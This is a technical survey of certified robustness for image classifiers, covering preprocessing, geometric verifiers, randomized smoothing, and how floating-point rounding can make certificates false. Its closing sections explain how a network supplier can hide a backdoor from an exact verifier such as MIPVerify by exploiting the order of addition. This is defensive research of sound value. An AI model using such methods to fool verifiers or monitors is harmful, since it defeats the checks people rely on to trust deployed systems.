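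The same treatment works badly for JPEG compression. At quality 50, its rounding errors can shift a 224 by 224 greyscale image by an ℓ2 distance of about 29, far more than current certificates cover. If the system only decodes JPEG files, a verifier can include decoding, because it is linear apart from rounding and clipping.

Smooth substitutes for JPEG do not solve the problem either. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) places a trainable version of JPEG compression before a classifier and trains the quantization settings together with the network. It reports better adversarial robustness but offers no certificate. A proof about such a layer would cover a system that runs the layer, but it would extend to a standard encoder only if someone also bounded the difference between the two.

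### Trying every transformed picture

If the attacker can only rotate, brighten or blur a picture, the possible inputs form a much smaller set than a norm ball, and sometimes a computer can try them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a program that does this. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, but VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest position on the grid, so a slightly different angle usually produces the same picture. The program calculates the angles at which some pixel moves to a new position and tests one picture for each interval between them. For a 224 by 224 image and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, there are at most 95,496 cases. Brightness changes of up to 100 levels need 200 cases.

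VeriVis runs the real system on every picture, so the result reflects any resizing, compression and rounding error inside that system, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same input. It needs no access to the network, and Pei and colleagues applied it to five commercial vision services as well as ten networks. At $0.001 per query, testing every rotation of one photograph on a commercial service would have cost about $95, so they restricted those tests to transformations with fewer cases.

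VeriVis verified the classifier MobileNet on an average of 31.7% of 100,000 ImageNet test photographs, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 70.7%. The average covers median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, each of which requires checking only three or four versions of a photograph. Enumeration finds a real counterexample whenever it fails to verify an image, so the low rate reflects the network's weakness, not a loose bound. Across all the transformations tested, running times for the two slowest networks ranged from 0.3 seconds to 31 minutes per image.

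Combining transformations multiplies the number of cases. Rotation and brightness together would give about 19 million pictures, which would take the classifier VGG-19 about 31 hours at the speed Pei and colleagues measured. The guarantee also depends on nearest-pixel rotation. With bilinear interpolation, the pixel values vary continuously with the angle, so the short list of cases no longer covers every result.

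### Bounding interpolation

Bilinear interpolation multiplies pixel values by weights that depend on position. An ordinary resize uses fixed positions, so its output is a linear function of the pixels. When a fixed image is rotated, the positions change with the angle, and the output is a nonlinear function of that angle. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) bounds this function with the DeepG system.

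DeepG encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines, or planes if several parameters vary. In one example, it bounds a pixel in a handwritten digit as the rotation angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG calculates the pixel's value at five random angles and uses linear programming to fit the line 1.07 − 0.90φ just below the five results. The true value could still fall below this line between the sampled angles, so DeepG uses a bound on how quickly the value can change to prove that it falls below by at most 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range. A standard verifier then checks the network on all pictures between the upper and lower bounds.

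Earlier methods passed ranges of values through each operation of the rotation separately, and the errors accumulated. For rotations of handwritten digits by up to 30 degrees, Balunovic and colleagues certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 7.1% for the range method. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. They also certified 91.1% of images for a residual network with 312,000 neurons, but only for rotations of up to 2 degrees. For that network, the verifier took almost nine minutes per image, while producing the bounds on the images took about 25 seconds.

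In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made the method much faster. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces the linear program with a formula that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once, and adds the transformation to the network as a first layer. The table gives the share of the first 100 test images each tool certified and the average time per image.

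| Images and transformation | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation up to 30° | 98%, 211 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65%, 2,390 s | 65%, 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 69%, 248 s | 75%, 0.83 s |
| Handwritten digits, shift up to 1 pixel | 98%, 461 s | 98%, 1.3 s |

Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary 20-core processor. The time saved lets users divide the range of angles more finely. Both tools certified 86% of the digits with six-degree pieces and 98%, the network's ordinary accuracy, with one-degree pieces.

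A competing tool, FGV, is faster still on handwritten digits when the network has been specially trained for it. On a CIFAR-10 network without that training, FGV certified at most 23% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG. The largest images Cohen and colleagues tested come from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On these, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in under four seconds per image.

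*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) searches for the worst combination of transformations without enclosing the whole set of transformed pictures. Its guarantee that the search converges depends on continuity. The paper proves that bilinear transformations change at a bounded rate, so a Lipschitz network remains Lipschitz when such a transformation is applied to its input. Rounding the transformed picture to 8 bits would break this continuity.

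DeepG and Super-DeepG likewise bound the interpolated values before any rounding. Their certificates cover only the stated transformations of one fixed picture. If an attacker rotates a photograph by one degree and also changes a few pixels, the guarantee does not apply unless the user adds those pixel changes to the verified region.

### Putting a camera before the network

Verification of aircraft and vehicle controllers sometimes includes the step where the camera forms the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) rewrites a pinhole camera as a ReLU network with weights calculated by hand, and places it before the network that controls an aircraft's landing. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input instead of an image, so the verifier has far fewer unknowns. The result holds for an ideal pinhole camera, which has no lens distortion, sensor noise or image compression.

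When no formula describes the scene well enough, researchers train a network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains an image generator to turn an aircraft's position into plausible pictures of a taxiway, then verifies the generator and controller as one network. The guarantee applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and a real camera could produce others. The paper also measures how well the generator covers the range of plausible images, but this measurement is not part of the proof.

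Later work makes this approach practical for longer sequences of decisions. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) combines several steps of the control loop into one larger network and applies the method to an emergency braking system. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) addresses the errors that the image model adds at every step. It uses a few simulations to estimate where in the set of starting states the controller's actions differ most, splits the set there, and verifies the pieces separately.

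Neither improvement makes the camera model a more accurate match for the real camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to mathematically model the wide range of real-world images a system might encounter.

### Smoothing the source image

Randomized smoothing can include preprocessing steps that other verifiers can't handle. The system adds noise to the source image and runs each noisy copy through the whole pipeline before the vote. The proof uses only the share of votes for each class, so it holds for any classifier, including one that begins with JPEG compression. The usual radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p), then applies to the source image.

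This works because the noise smooths out the discontinuity. In the earlier JPEG example, changing one pixel by one level moved the decoded block by 99 levels. If the system first adds noise with σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, compression may turn any noisy copy into a different block whether or not the attacker has changed the pixel. The one-level change shifts the distribution of noisy copies so little that no class can gain or lose more than about 0.6% of the votes.

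*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) applied the method to four commercial vision services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose internal image processing was unknown. Because the services' classifiers had not been trained on noisy images, a separate network removed noise from each copy before it was sent to the service. The certificate applies to the whole arrangement, including the noise, the denoiser and the vote, but not to a service that receives a single photograph and answers it directly.

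The tests used only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius. Even if all 100 copies receive the same label, the result shows with 99.9% confidence only that noisy copies receive that label at least 93.3% of the time, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the limit rises to about 3.8σ, but this takes a thousand times as many model runs. Smoothing also has flaws in floating-point arithmetic, although *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports a corrected version with almost the same certified accuracy on ImageNet.

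A larger source image can tolerate more noise if the pipeline averages pixels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves this for 2 by 2 averaging. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2σ on each source pixel becomes noise with a standard deviation of σ after averaging, so the small-image classifier receives the same noise as before and the certified ℓ2 radius doubles. The conversion rule gives exactly the same radius, so it makes no difference whether the system adds noise before or after this resize.

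The choice matters more when a pipeline enlarges the picture. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) smooths a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. It adds noise to a 64 by 64 picture, enlarges the result to 384 by 384 with bilinear interpolation, normalizes it and runs the model. Its radii refer to the 64 by 64 picture. The conversion rule would divide a radius certified on the enlarged picture by 6.

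Smoothing is a poor choice against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. The usual way to obtain an ℓ∞ radius is to divide the ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of values, as *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) does in its experiments. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on a 224 by 224 colour image then gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66 grey levels, which covers no 8-bit image except the original. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and found that certified ℓ2 radii do not grow substantially with resolution at a fixed noise level, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks almost as fast as the square root of the number of values grows.

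Smoothing the source can make this worse. Suppose a pipeline shrinks an 896 by 896 colour picture to 224 by 224 with the nearest-neighbour method. Noise on the ignored pixels has no effect, so the ℓ2 radius on the source is still 1. Converting it to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing by the square root of the 2.4 million source values gives 0.16 grey levels. Converting the radius on the tensor first gives 0.66 levels, and the same bound holds on the source because the resize has an ℓ∞ constant of 1.

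### Common pipelines without a certificate

No published deterministic certificate appears to cover a standard ImageNet pipeline, such as PyTorch's for ResNet-50, from JPEG file to label. Verifiers can represent each preprocessing step, but the free rounding errors and the size of the network make the problem much harder than those in the published examples. Qu and colleagues used an encoder for 32 by 32 images, and the networks that Cohen and colleagues verified were also small by ImageNet standards.

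Services that recompress every upload also seem to lack a deterministic certificate, because no published verifier appears to handle JPEG's coarse rounding. Smoothing can cover recompression, but only from the decoded pixels onwards and if the service itself adds the noise and takes the vote. A norm ball around the file's bytes isn't useful, because changing one byte can alter the whole decoded picture.

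A norm ball contains only pictures with the same dimensions as the original, which leaves a further gap for services that accept pictures of any size. If an attacker submits the same photograph at three times the width and height, none of the certificates described here covers it, however small the visible change. The operator can accept only fixed dimensions, or certify each upload separately at its own size.

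## Can rounding error break the certificate of an ordinary trained network?

Rounding error can make a certificate false for an ordinary trained network, but only when the network's answer changes almost exactly at the edge of the certified ball. Researchers have produced false certificates by choosing the image, the radius or both for that purpose. Murray searched roughly 22,500 certified images from ordinary test data, using standard radii and only 8-bit changes, and found no false certificates.

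### Barely certified images

Let m(x) be the smallest margin for a fixed class c anywhere in the ball around x. If m(x) is positive, the network assigns class c throughout the ball. Suppose m is positive at one image and the network assigns a second image to a different class. Then m is negative at the second image.

In exact arithmetic a neural network is a continuous function, so m is continuous too. As one image gradually changes into the other, m must pass through every value in between, including 10^-6, 10^-9 and any smaller positive number. Jia and Rinard use this argument to prove that such a network always has inputs with a valid certificate and an arbitrarily thin margin.

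32-bit arithmetic cannot resolve margins this thin. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10^-6 apart. If two classes have exact scores near 10 that differ by 10^-9, the computed scores may be equal or in the wrong order.

### Dimming an image until the proof barely holds

Jia and Rinard turned the argument into an attack on MIPVerify, an exact verifier that writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. Their attacker can submit any array of 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1 but cannot change the network. The attack has three steps.

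First, the attacker dims a certified test image by multiplying every pixel value by a factor α between 0 and 1. A binary search finds a value of α at which MIPVerify certifies the image but does not certify it when α is smaller by less than 10^-7. The solver often becomes extremely slow near this threshold, so the search switches to a grid of 16 values when a query takes too long.

Next, the attacker looks for the image with the smallest margin in the ball around the dimmed image. MIPVerify can check whether the margin stays above some value τ instead of zero. The attacker adjusts τ until the smallest margin lies between two values 10^-7 apart. MIPVerify's counterexample for the larger value is an image in the ball whose margin is almost as small as possible.

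Finally, the attacker runs the real program on that image and adds random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of it. The attacker repeats this for up to 1,000 rounds, keeping each change that lowers the computed margin and stays within the ball. In exact arithmetic, such small changes would hardly affect the scores. Jia and Rinard tested the effect in floating point by changing one pixel value in one image by up to 10^-6. No neuron switched on or off, so the exact scores would have changed linearly, but the computed scores fluctuated irregularly.

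They trained two small networks to resist attacks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They then picked 32 certified images at random from each dataset and attacked them with each of the five convolution routines mentioned earlier, some of which come from cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks. The certificate proved false in 82 of the 320 cases.

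| Convolution routine | MNIST successes, out of 32 | CIFAR-10 successes, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd routine saves time by rearranging the calculation, which makes its rounding errors larger. The attack succeeded in half of its 64 cases.

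The main difficulty was finding a point where the margin was small enough. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the real program's margin at the worst point was below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative before any random changes. In the failed cases, the margin at this point was larger because the solver ran out of time or its arithmetic differed from the program's. A faster solver might therefore raise the success rate.

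The false certificates were for dimmed images, and the experiment doesn't show that any of the 64 original images had one. It also doesn't separate rounding error in the network from numerical error in Gurobi. Jia and Rinard allowed about 3 × 10^-6 in the margin for Gurobi's error when they searched for the worst point.

CROWN, a less exact verifier that uses bound propagation, did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its lower bound on the margin is usually well below the true minimum, so it does not certify images whose true margin is tiny. This gap leaves room for rounding error, but it is not guaranteed to be large enough.

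### When the certifier computes too large a radius

The certifier's own rounding can also produce a false certificate. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b, and answers according to the sign. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from x to the boundary has an exact formula:

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A certificate with this radius is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. It also leaves no room for error, because any larger radius includes points on the other side of the boundary.

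With w = (1, 1), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 3 and the true radius is 3/√2, or about 2.12132034. In 32-bit arithmetic, √2 rounds down to 1.41421354. Dividing 3 by this number and rounding again gives 2.12132049, which is too large by about 1.4 × 10^-7. The point (0.5, −0.50000006) is about 2.12132039 from x, between the true and computed radii. Its score is negative, so the classifier's answer changes inside the computed radius.

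Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, developed a rounding search to find such points. Ordinary attacks take steps that are too coarse, and trying every point is impossible because even the interval from 10 to 10 + 2^-32 contains about 131,000 64-bit numbers. The search first moves exactly the computed radius from x, straight towards the decision boundary. It then tries thousands of nearby points, shifting each component of the perturbation by up to two floating-point numbers in either direction, and checks whether any of them changes the classification.

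The attacker must also show that the new point lies within the radius, and rounding affects the computed distance too. Jin and colleagues therefore report results under two threat models. In the weak model, the distance computed in ordinary floating point must not exceed the radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance must not exceed it. Only a success in the strong model shows that the certificate is false, because a success in the weak model may just mean that rounding made the computed distance slightly too small.

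For neural networks, they used the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. The attack follows the local linear direction in steps of 10^-5 until the network's answer changes, then runs a verifier on the exact distance travelled. It succeeds if the verifier certifies that distance. They tested the attack on β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and on a mixed-integer verifier that uses Gurobi.

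| Classifier and certifier | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits, exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% (53 of 2,078) | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons and positive hidden weights, mixed-integer verifier | 60.76% (5,108 of 8,406) | not tested |
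| Ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% (1,531 of 9,671) | not tested |

The success rate for random linear classifiers levels off at 50% because rounding is about as likely to make the radius too small as too large. In 64-bit arithmetic the errors are around 10^-15.

The digit classifiers give a better idea of how rare false certificates are for trained classifiers. Jin and colleagues trained 45 of them, one for each pair of digits, and tested each on about 2,000 images. The attack worked against 44 classifiers in the weak model and 11 in the strong model. In the strong model, it usually succeeded on only one image per classifier, for a total of about 15 successes in some 90,000 attempts.

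The network results need more caution. The β-CROWN test used a tiny network whose hidden weights and biases were all positive, so on images its neurons were always active and the network was linear. Bound propagation is exact for a linear function, so β-CROWN's bounds had none of the slack that would help absorb rounding error on a normal network. The ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons is more realistic. The attack's success rate there is probably lower than on the positive-weight network because the attack doesn't always find the nearest point on a curved boundary, and the verifier then correctly refuses to certify that distance.

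The attack moved in steps of 10^-5, so the altered image could lie up to 10^-5 beyond the boundary. Solvers like Gurobi accept answers that violate a constraint by a small tolerance. The 15.83% may therefore reflect solver tolerance as well as rounding.

Jin and colleagues consider their attack stronger than Jia and Rinard's because it works on unaltered test images. But their attack has the advantage of using a radius that ends almost exactly at the decision boundary, whereas Jia and Rinard fixed the radius and adjusted the image. Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing.

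### Subtracting a safety allowance

Subtracting a fixed amount γ from every radius seems like an easy remedy because the errors in these examples are so small. For one digit classified as a 1, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 on the scale from 0 to 255. The adversarial image, which the classifier labelled 0, had a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. Reducing the radius by a millionth would have excluded this image.

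No single γ works for every classifier, because the error depends on the model and the input. The earlier bound on rounded sums shows how. The error in w·x is at most about n × u times the sum of the absolute products, and this sum is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ removes the weights. Once the errors from computing ‖w‖ and from the division are included, the error in the radius is at most about

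n × u × (‖x‖ + R),

provided the input has more than a few values. For a 784-pixel digit on the scale from 0 to 1 and a radius of 2, this is about 3 × 10^-12 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.0014 in 32-bit arithmetic. An allowance of 10^-6 is thus provably sufficient in the first case and not in the second.

Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the radius reaches about 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 from the radius is not enough to cover it. The classifier's weights are 3.3 × 10^-9, while its inputs and its constant are 3.3 × 10^9. Its true radius is therefore above 10^16, and an error of 1,000 is less than one part in a trillion of that. The example shows that no fixed allowance is enough for every classifier, but it doesn't suggest that image classifiers have errors close to this size.

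Jia and Rinard reject the equivalent fix for exact verifiers, which is to verify a radius of 0.1 but claim only 0.09999. Nobody has proved a limit on the numerical error of these verifiers, and it can be much larger on some networks. They cite a report that MIPVerify returned "not a number" for networks that had been made smaller by removing connections.

### Interval arithmetic

A certifier can calculate how large the rounding error might be instead of guessing an allowance. In interval arithmetic, it replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. To add two intervals, it adds the lower limits and rounds down, then adds the upper limits and rounds up. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their limits, again rounding outwards. Each interval, including the final one, therefore contains the exact answer. The certifier reports the lower limit of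 the radius.

In the example above, √2 lies between the neighbouring 32-bit numbers 1.41421354 and 1.41421366. Dividing 3 by each and rounding outwards gives a radius between 2.1213200 and 2.1213205. The certifier reports the lower bound, 2.1213200, which is safely below the true value of 2.1213203 and differs from it by about 3 × 10^-7.

Jin and colleagues prove that this method works for any certifier that is sound in exact arithmetic, as long as every operation has a version that rounds outwards. When they applied it to the random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack fell to 0% in both threat models. They left its use in network verifiers to future work.

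The repair covers only the calculation of the radius. Rounding in the deployed classifier still needs a separate bound, although the attack results suggest that the gap between the lower limit and the true radius is often large enough to offset it.

### A certifier without rounding errors

Another way to remove rounding from the certifier is to calculate with exact fractions, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did for a Lipschitz certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that the program itself, not only the mathematics behind it, certifies correctly for a network that runs in real arithmetic.

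An earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues had several faults. One was that rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very tiny weights, which would mean that no change to the input can affect the output.

Another fault was an ordinary programming error, which affected normal networks more seriously. The certifier accepted any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that made every score zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

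The earlier certifier also estimated Lipschitz constants by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. For a layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, the true constant is 2. Power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1) gives 1.58, then 1.84, then 1.96. The certified radius is the margin divided by the constant, so stopping at 1.84 makes the radius about 8% too large. That error is far larger than the rounding errors discussed above, and it would occur even in exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. For the same layer, it gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001. Stopping early therefore makes the radius smaller than necessary, which keeps the certificate valid.

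A Lipschitz certifier usually overestimates how much the margin can fall, so it was unclear whether rounding in the network could make any of Tobler and colleagues' certificates false.

### Counterexamples at tiny radii

Murray tested this on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, each with eight to twelve hidden layers. The certifier made no rounding errors, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

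The cushion shrinks with the radius, but the rounding error does not. A Lipschitz certifier bounds the fall in the margin within a ball of radius ε by L × ε. Suppose L is 5, but the margin can really fall by only a quarter of this bound. The cushion is then 3.75 × ε. At a radius of 0.3, it is about 1.1, far larger than the rounding errors in a small 32-bit network. At a radius of 10^-7, it is less than 4 × 10^-7, which rounding errors can exceed.

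Murray's first search therefore looked for false certificates very close to the decision boundary. It started from a test image and used the DeepFool attack to find a nearby point with a different answer. It then repeatedly halved the line segment between the two until it found a point x that the certifier accepted, even though the program gave a different answer at a point x′ within the certified radius. Finally, it moved x as far from x′ as it could without losing the certificate. A separate check in exact arithmetic confirmed each pair.

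The search found counterexamples for all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. Repeating the search in other number formats showed that the radii vary with the precision of the arithmetic.

| Format in which the network runs | Unit roundoff | Radii of the false certificates | Largest radius in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 | 2.3 |
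| 32-bit | 6 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 | 0.0005 |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10^-16 | 1 × 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 | 10^-12 |

These results prove that a loose Lipschitz bound doesn't make a certificate sound for a network running in floating point. The certified points are still recognizable images, but they are no longer the original test images, and in 32-bit arithmetic the radii are far too small to matter for most purposes.

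A second search tested the certificates that a user would rely on. It took every test image that the certifier accepted at the network's standard ℓ2 radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). It then ran a 200-step gradient attack with five restarts inside the ball of that radius around each image. After each step it rounded the attacked image to whole grey levels, moved it back into the ball if necessary and classified it with the 32-bit program. It found no certified image with a differently classified 8-bit neighbour within the radius.

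The attack can miss a counterexample, so the failed search doesn't prove that none exists. The result is still plausible, because most images passed the certifier's check with extra margin, and the Lipschitz bound added more.

### Practical importance for 8-bit images

Murray found 32-bit counterexamples only at radii up to roughly 1/2,000 of a grey level (0.0039), so no ball in which Murray found one contains two 8-bit images. Jia and Rinard's dimmed images and Jin and colleagues' adversarial images also depend on differences far smaller than a grey level. None of the three studies found a pair of 8-bit images that falsified a certificate for a normally trained network. These methods are therefore of little use to an attacker who can only upload 8-bit files, but an attacker who can submit floating-point arrays directly could use them.

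Even for the second attacker, the gain is small. In these attacks the network's answer changes near the edge of the certified ball, so the certificate overstates the safe radius by only a tiny amount. An attacker able to make changes slightly larger than the certificate allows could usually fool the network without exploiting rounding. Since benchmark radii such as 0.1 are round numbers and not limits on what real attackers can do, an error in the seventh decimal place rarely changes the practical risk.

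A rough estimate shows why fixed radii give so few false certificates. If the images' smallest margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and rounding can overturn any margin below 10^-5, then only about one image in a million is at risk, even with an exact verifier. A certifier that reports the largest possible radius for each image is much more vulnerable to rounding error, because every certificate is at the limit of what it can prove. Reporting 1.30 instead of 1.3082697 would avoid nearly all such errors in practice, but it would not prove that none remain.

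False certificates are still possible on the 8-bit grid. The continuity argument no longer applies, because an 8-bit image can change only in whole steps. But brightening any subset of the pixels in a 28 by 28 digit by one level already gives about 10^236 possible images. Some of them probably have extremely thin margins, and an attacker who can choose the certified image might be able to find one. Murray's second search covered only images from the test sets and used a Lipschitz certifier, which has a larger cushion against rounding error than an exact verifier such as MIPVerify.

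The reassuring result also depends on rounding errors being small. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic never checks this, and Murray made the errors larger by altering the networks' weights.

Low-precision arithmetic can enlarge them without tampering. The largest radius in the 16-bit test was 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels. A ball of that radius contains 8-bit images in which up to five pixel values differ by one level, so rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic are large enough to matter on the 8-bit grid. Murray ran the 8-bit search only on 32-bit networks, which leaves open whether it would find false certificates for normally trained networks in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit test also rounded every intermediate result to 16 bits. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should make the errors smaller.

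## Can a network pass verification and behave differently once deployed?

Someone who supplies a network's weights can design it to pass verification and behave differently once deployed. Szász and colleagues built a network that misclassifies nearly everything in 32-bit arithmetic, yet verifiers certified it on almost all the images they checked. In the previous section's attacks, the weights were fixed, so the attacker had to find an input where a tiny rounding error mattered. An attacker who chooses the weights can make the rounding error as large as necessary.

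Even without an attacker, the same weights give slightly different outputs on different machines. This variation seldom changes an ordinary network's answer.

### The same weights on different machines

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms that differed in processor, number of cores and memory, keeping the software, weights and input images the same. A single network and image produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities.

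On CPUs, results differed mainly because the processors' vector instructions had different widths. These instructions add several numbers at once, so their width determines how the program groups a long sum. The number of cores also mattered. Nine processor types gave five different results on two-core machines but only three with 16 or more cores, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions.

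GPU outputs varied for another reason. Just before the first image, the software times several convolution algorithms and picks the fastest for each layer. It times each algorithm only once, so other activity on the machine can change the choice. One Nvidia P100 processed the same image 33 times, using six different sequences of algorithms and producing four different results. Across all GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied from run to run, while CPU outputs never did.

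On a single computer, Szász and colleagues found signs that the software library and the batch size (the number of images a program processes together) also affect the order in which a program adds up the same numbers. Their evidence comes from specially built networks described below.

These differences rarely change a label. In a conference presentation, Schlögl and colleagues showed an image that two Intel processors classified as a shirt with a confidence of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor classified as a coat with a confidence of 0.49999996. For another image, the confidence changed only from 0.98742348 to 0.98742346, and all three processors produced the label "shirt". *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that whether the label changes also depends on the margin in medical images.

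Compilers for neural networks, which rewrite a model to make it run faster, have a similar effect. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 100 random images per model and found that the outputs changed by less than a millionth and the labels stayed the same. They then searched for inputs for which a model's two highest scores were nearly equal. In 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face, they found input patterns that changed the prediction after compilation.

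*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can also construct such inputs for a particular pair of mathematical libraries. An article from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, gives the example of an image that a network might label a cat with Intel's library and a dog with Nvidia's.

### When only the order of a sum changes

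On a GPU, many threads often add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) showed that the varying order alone can change a classification. The researchers used a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and chose points exactly on its decision boundary, where the correct score is zero. Over 1,000 identical runs, the computed score was sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative.

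When the researchers deliberately rearranged the sum, the scores spread over a range about three times as wide as in repeated runs, so repeated runs alone had understated the problem. When they moved the points away from the boundary, ordinary runs stopped changing the answer at a distance of about 0.7 billionths, but deliberate rearrangement could still change it up to about 2.4 billionths.

Another program on the same GPU can influence the order of addition. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications in the background and used an automatic search to find the matrix size that most favoured a chosen answer. Running that size produced the chosen answer at least 82.7% of the time for points close to the boundary, but had no effect once the points were 2.4 billionths away. They also studied graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite each other,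 and concluded that standard tests that ignore the order of addition may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%.

When a network is trained normally and runs in 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest margin in the ball is probably larger than this variation for most certified test images, given how rarely the attacks in the previous section succeeded at standard radii. However, an attacker who supplies the weights can choose them so that the margin is no larger than the variation.

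### Hiding a backdoor from an exact verifier

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network shows only under a condition its creator chose, such as a particular pattern in the image. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid such a backdoor from the exact verifier MIPVerify.

Their method relies on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic with ω = 2^54, the sum ω + 1 − ω gives 0 instead of 1. Their simplest network takes one number x between 0 and 1. One of its neurons computes

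ω × B(x) − ω + 1,

and outputs zero if the result is negative. B(x) equals 1 when x is at most 0.5 and falls below 1 when x is larger. The neuron therefore outputs 1 in the lower half of the range and almost immediately drops to 0 in the upper half, and the network assigns the two halves to different classes.

The deployed program adds the constant 1 last, so it computes the neuron correctly. In MIPVerify, however, the user cannot control the order in which the optimization solver combines the numbers. If the solver loses the 1, the neuron seems to output 0 everywhere, so the whole range seems to belong to one class. Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 was classified differently from x = 0.75. With each of three solvers, and for every setting they tried, it wrongly reported that none was.

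They then built this neuron into an MNIST network. The top left pixel is black in every MNIST image. If its value rises above 0.05, the modified network shifts its answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify checked the network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and reported that 4.38% of the test images failed, the same percentage as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, because brightening that pixel by 13 grey levels changes the answer for any image.

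An attacker can exploit this false certificate with an ordinary 8-bit file. The certificate is also false for the ideal network in exact arithmetic, where ω − ω + 1 equals 1, so the error is entirely in the verifier's calculation.

A weight as large as 2^54 would attract attention, but an attacker can replace it with smaller weights spread over many layers, since the product of 20 weights of about 6.5, or 50 of about 2.1, is also roughly 2^54. Networks disguised this way misled MIPVerify with all three solvers in 92% to 99% of cases, and in every case when ω was larger.

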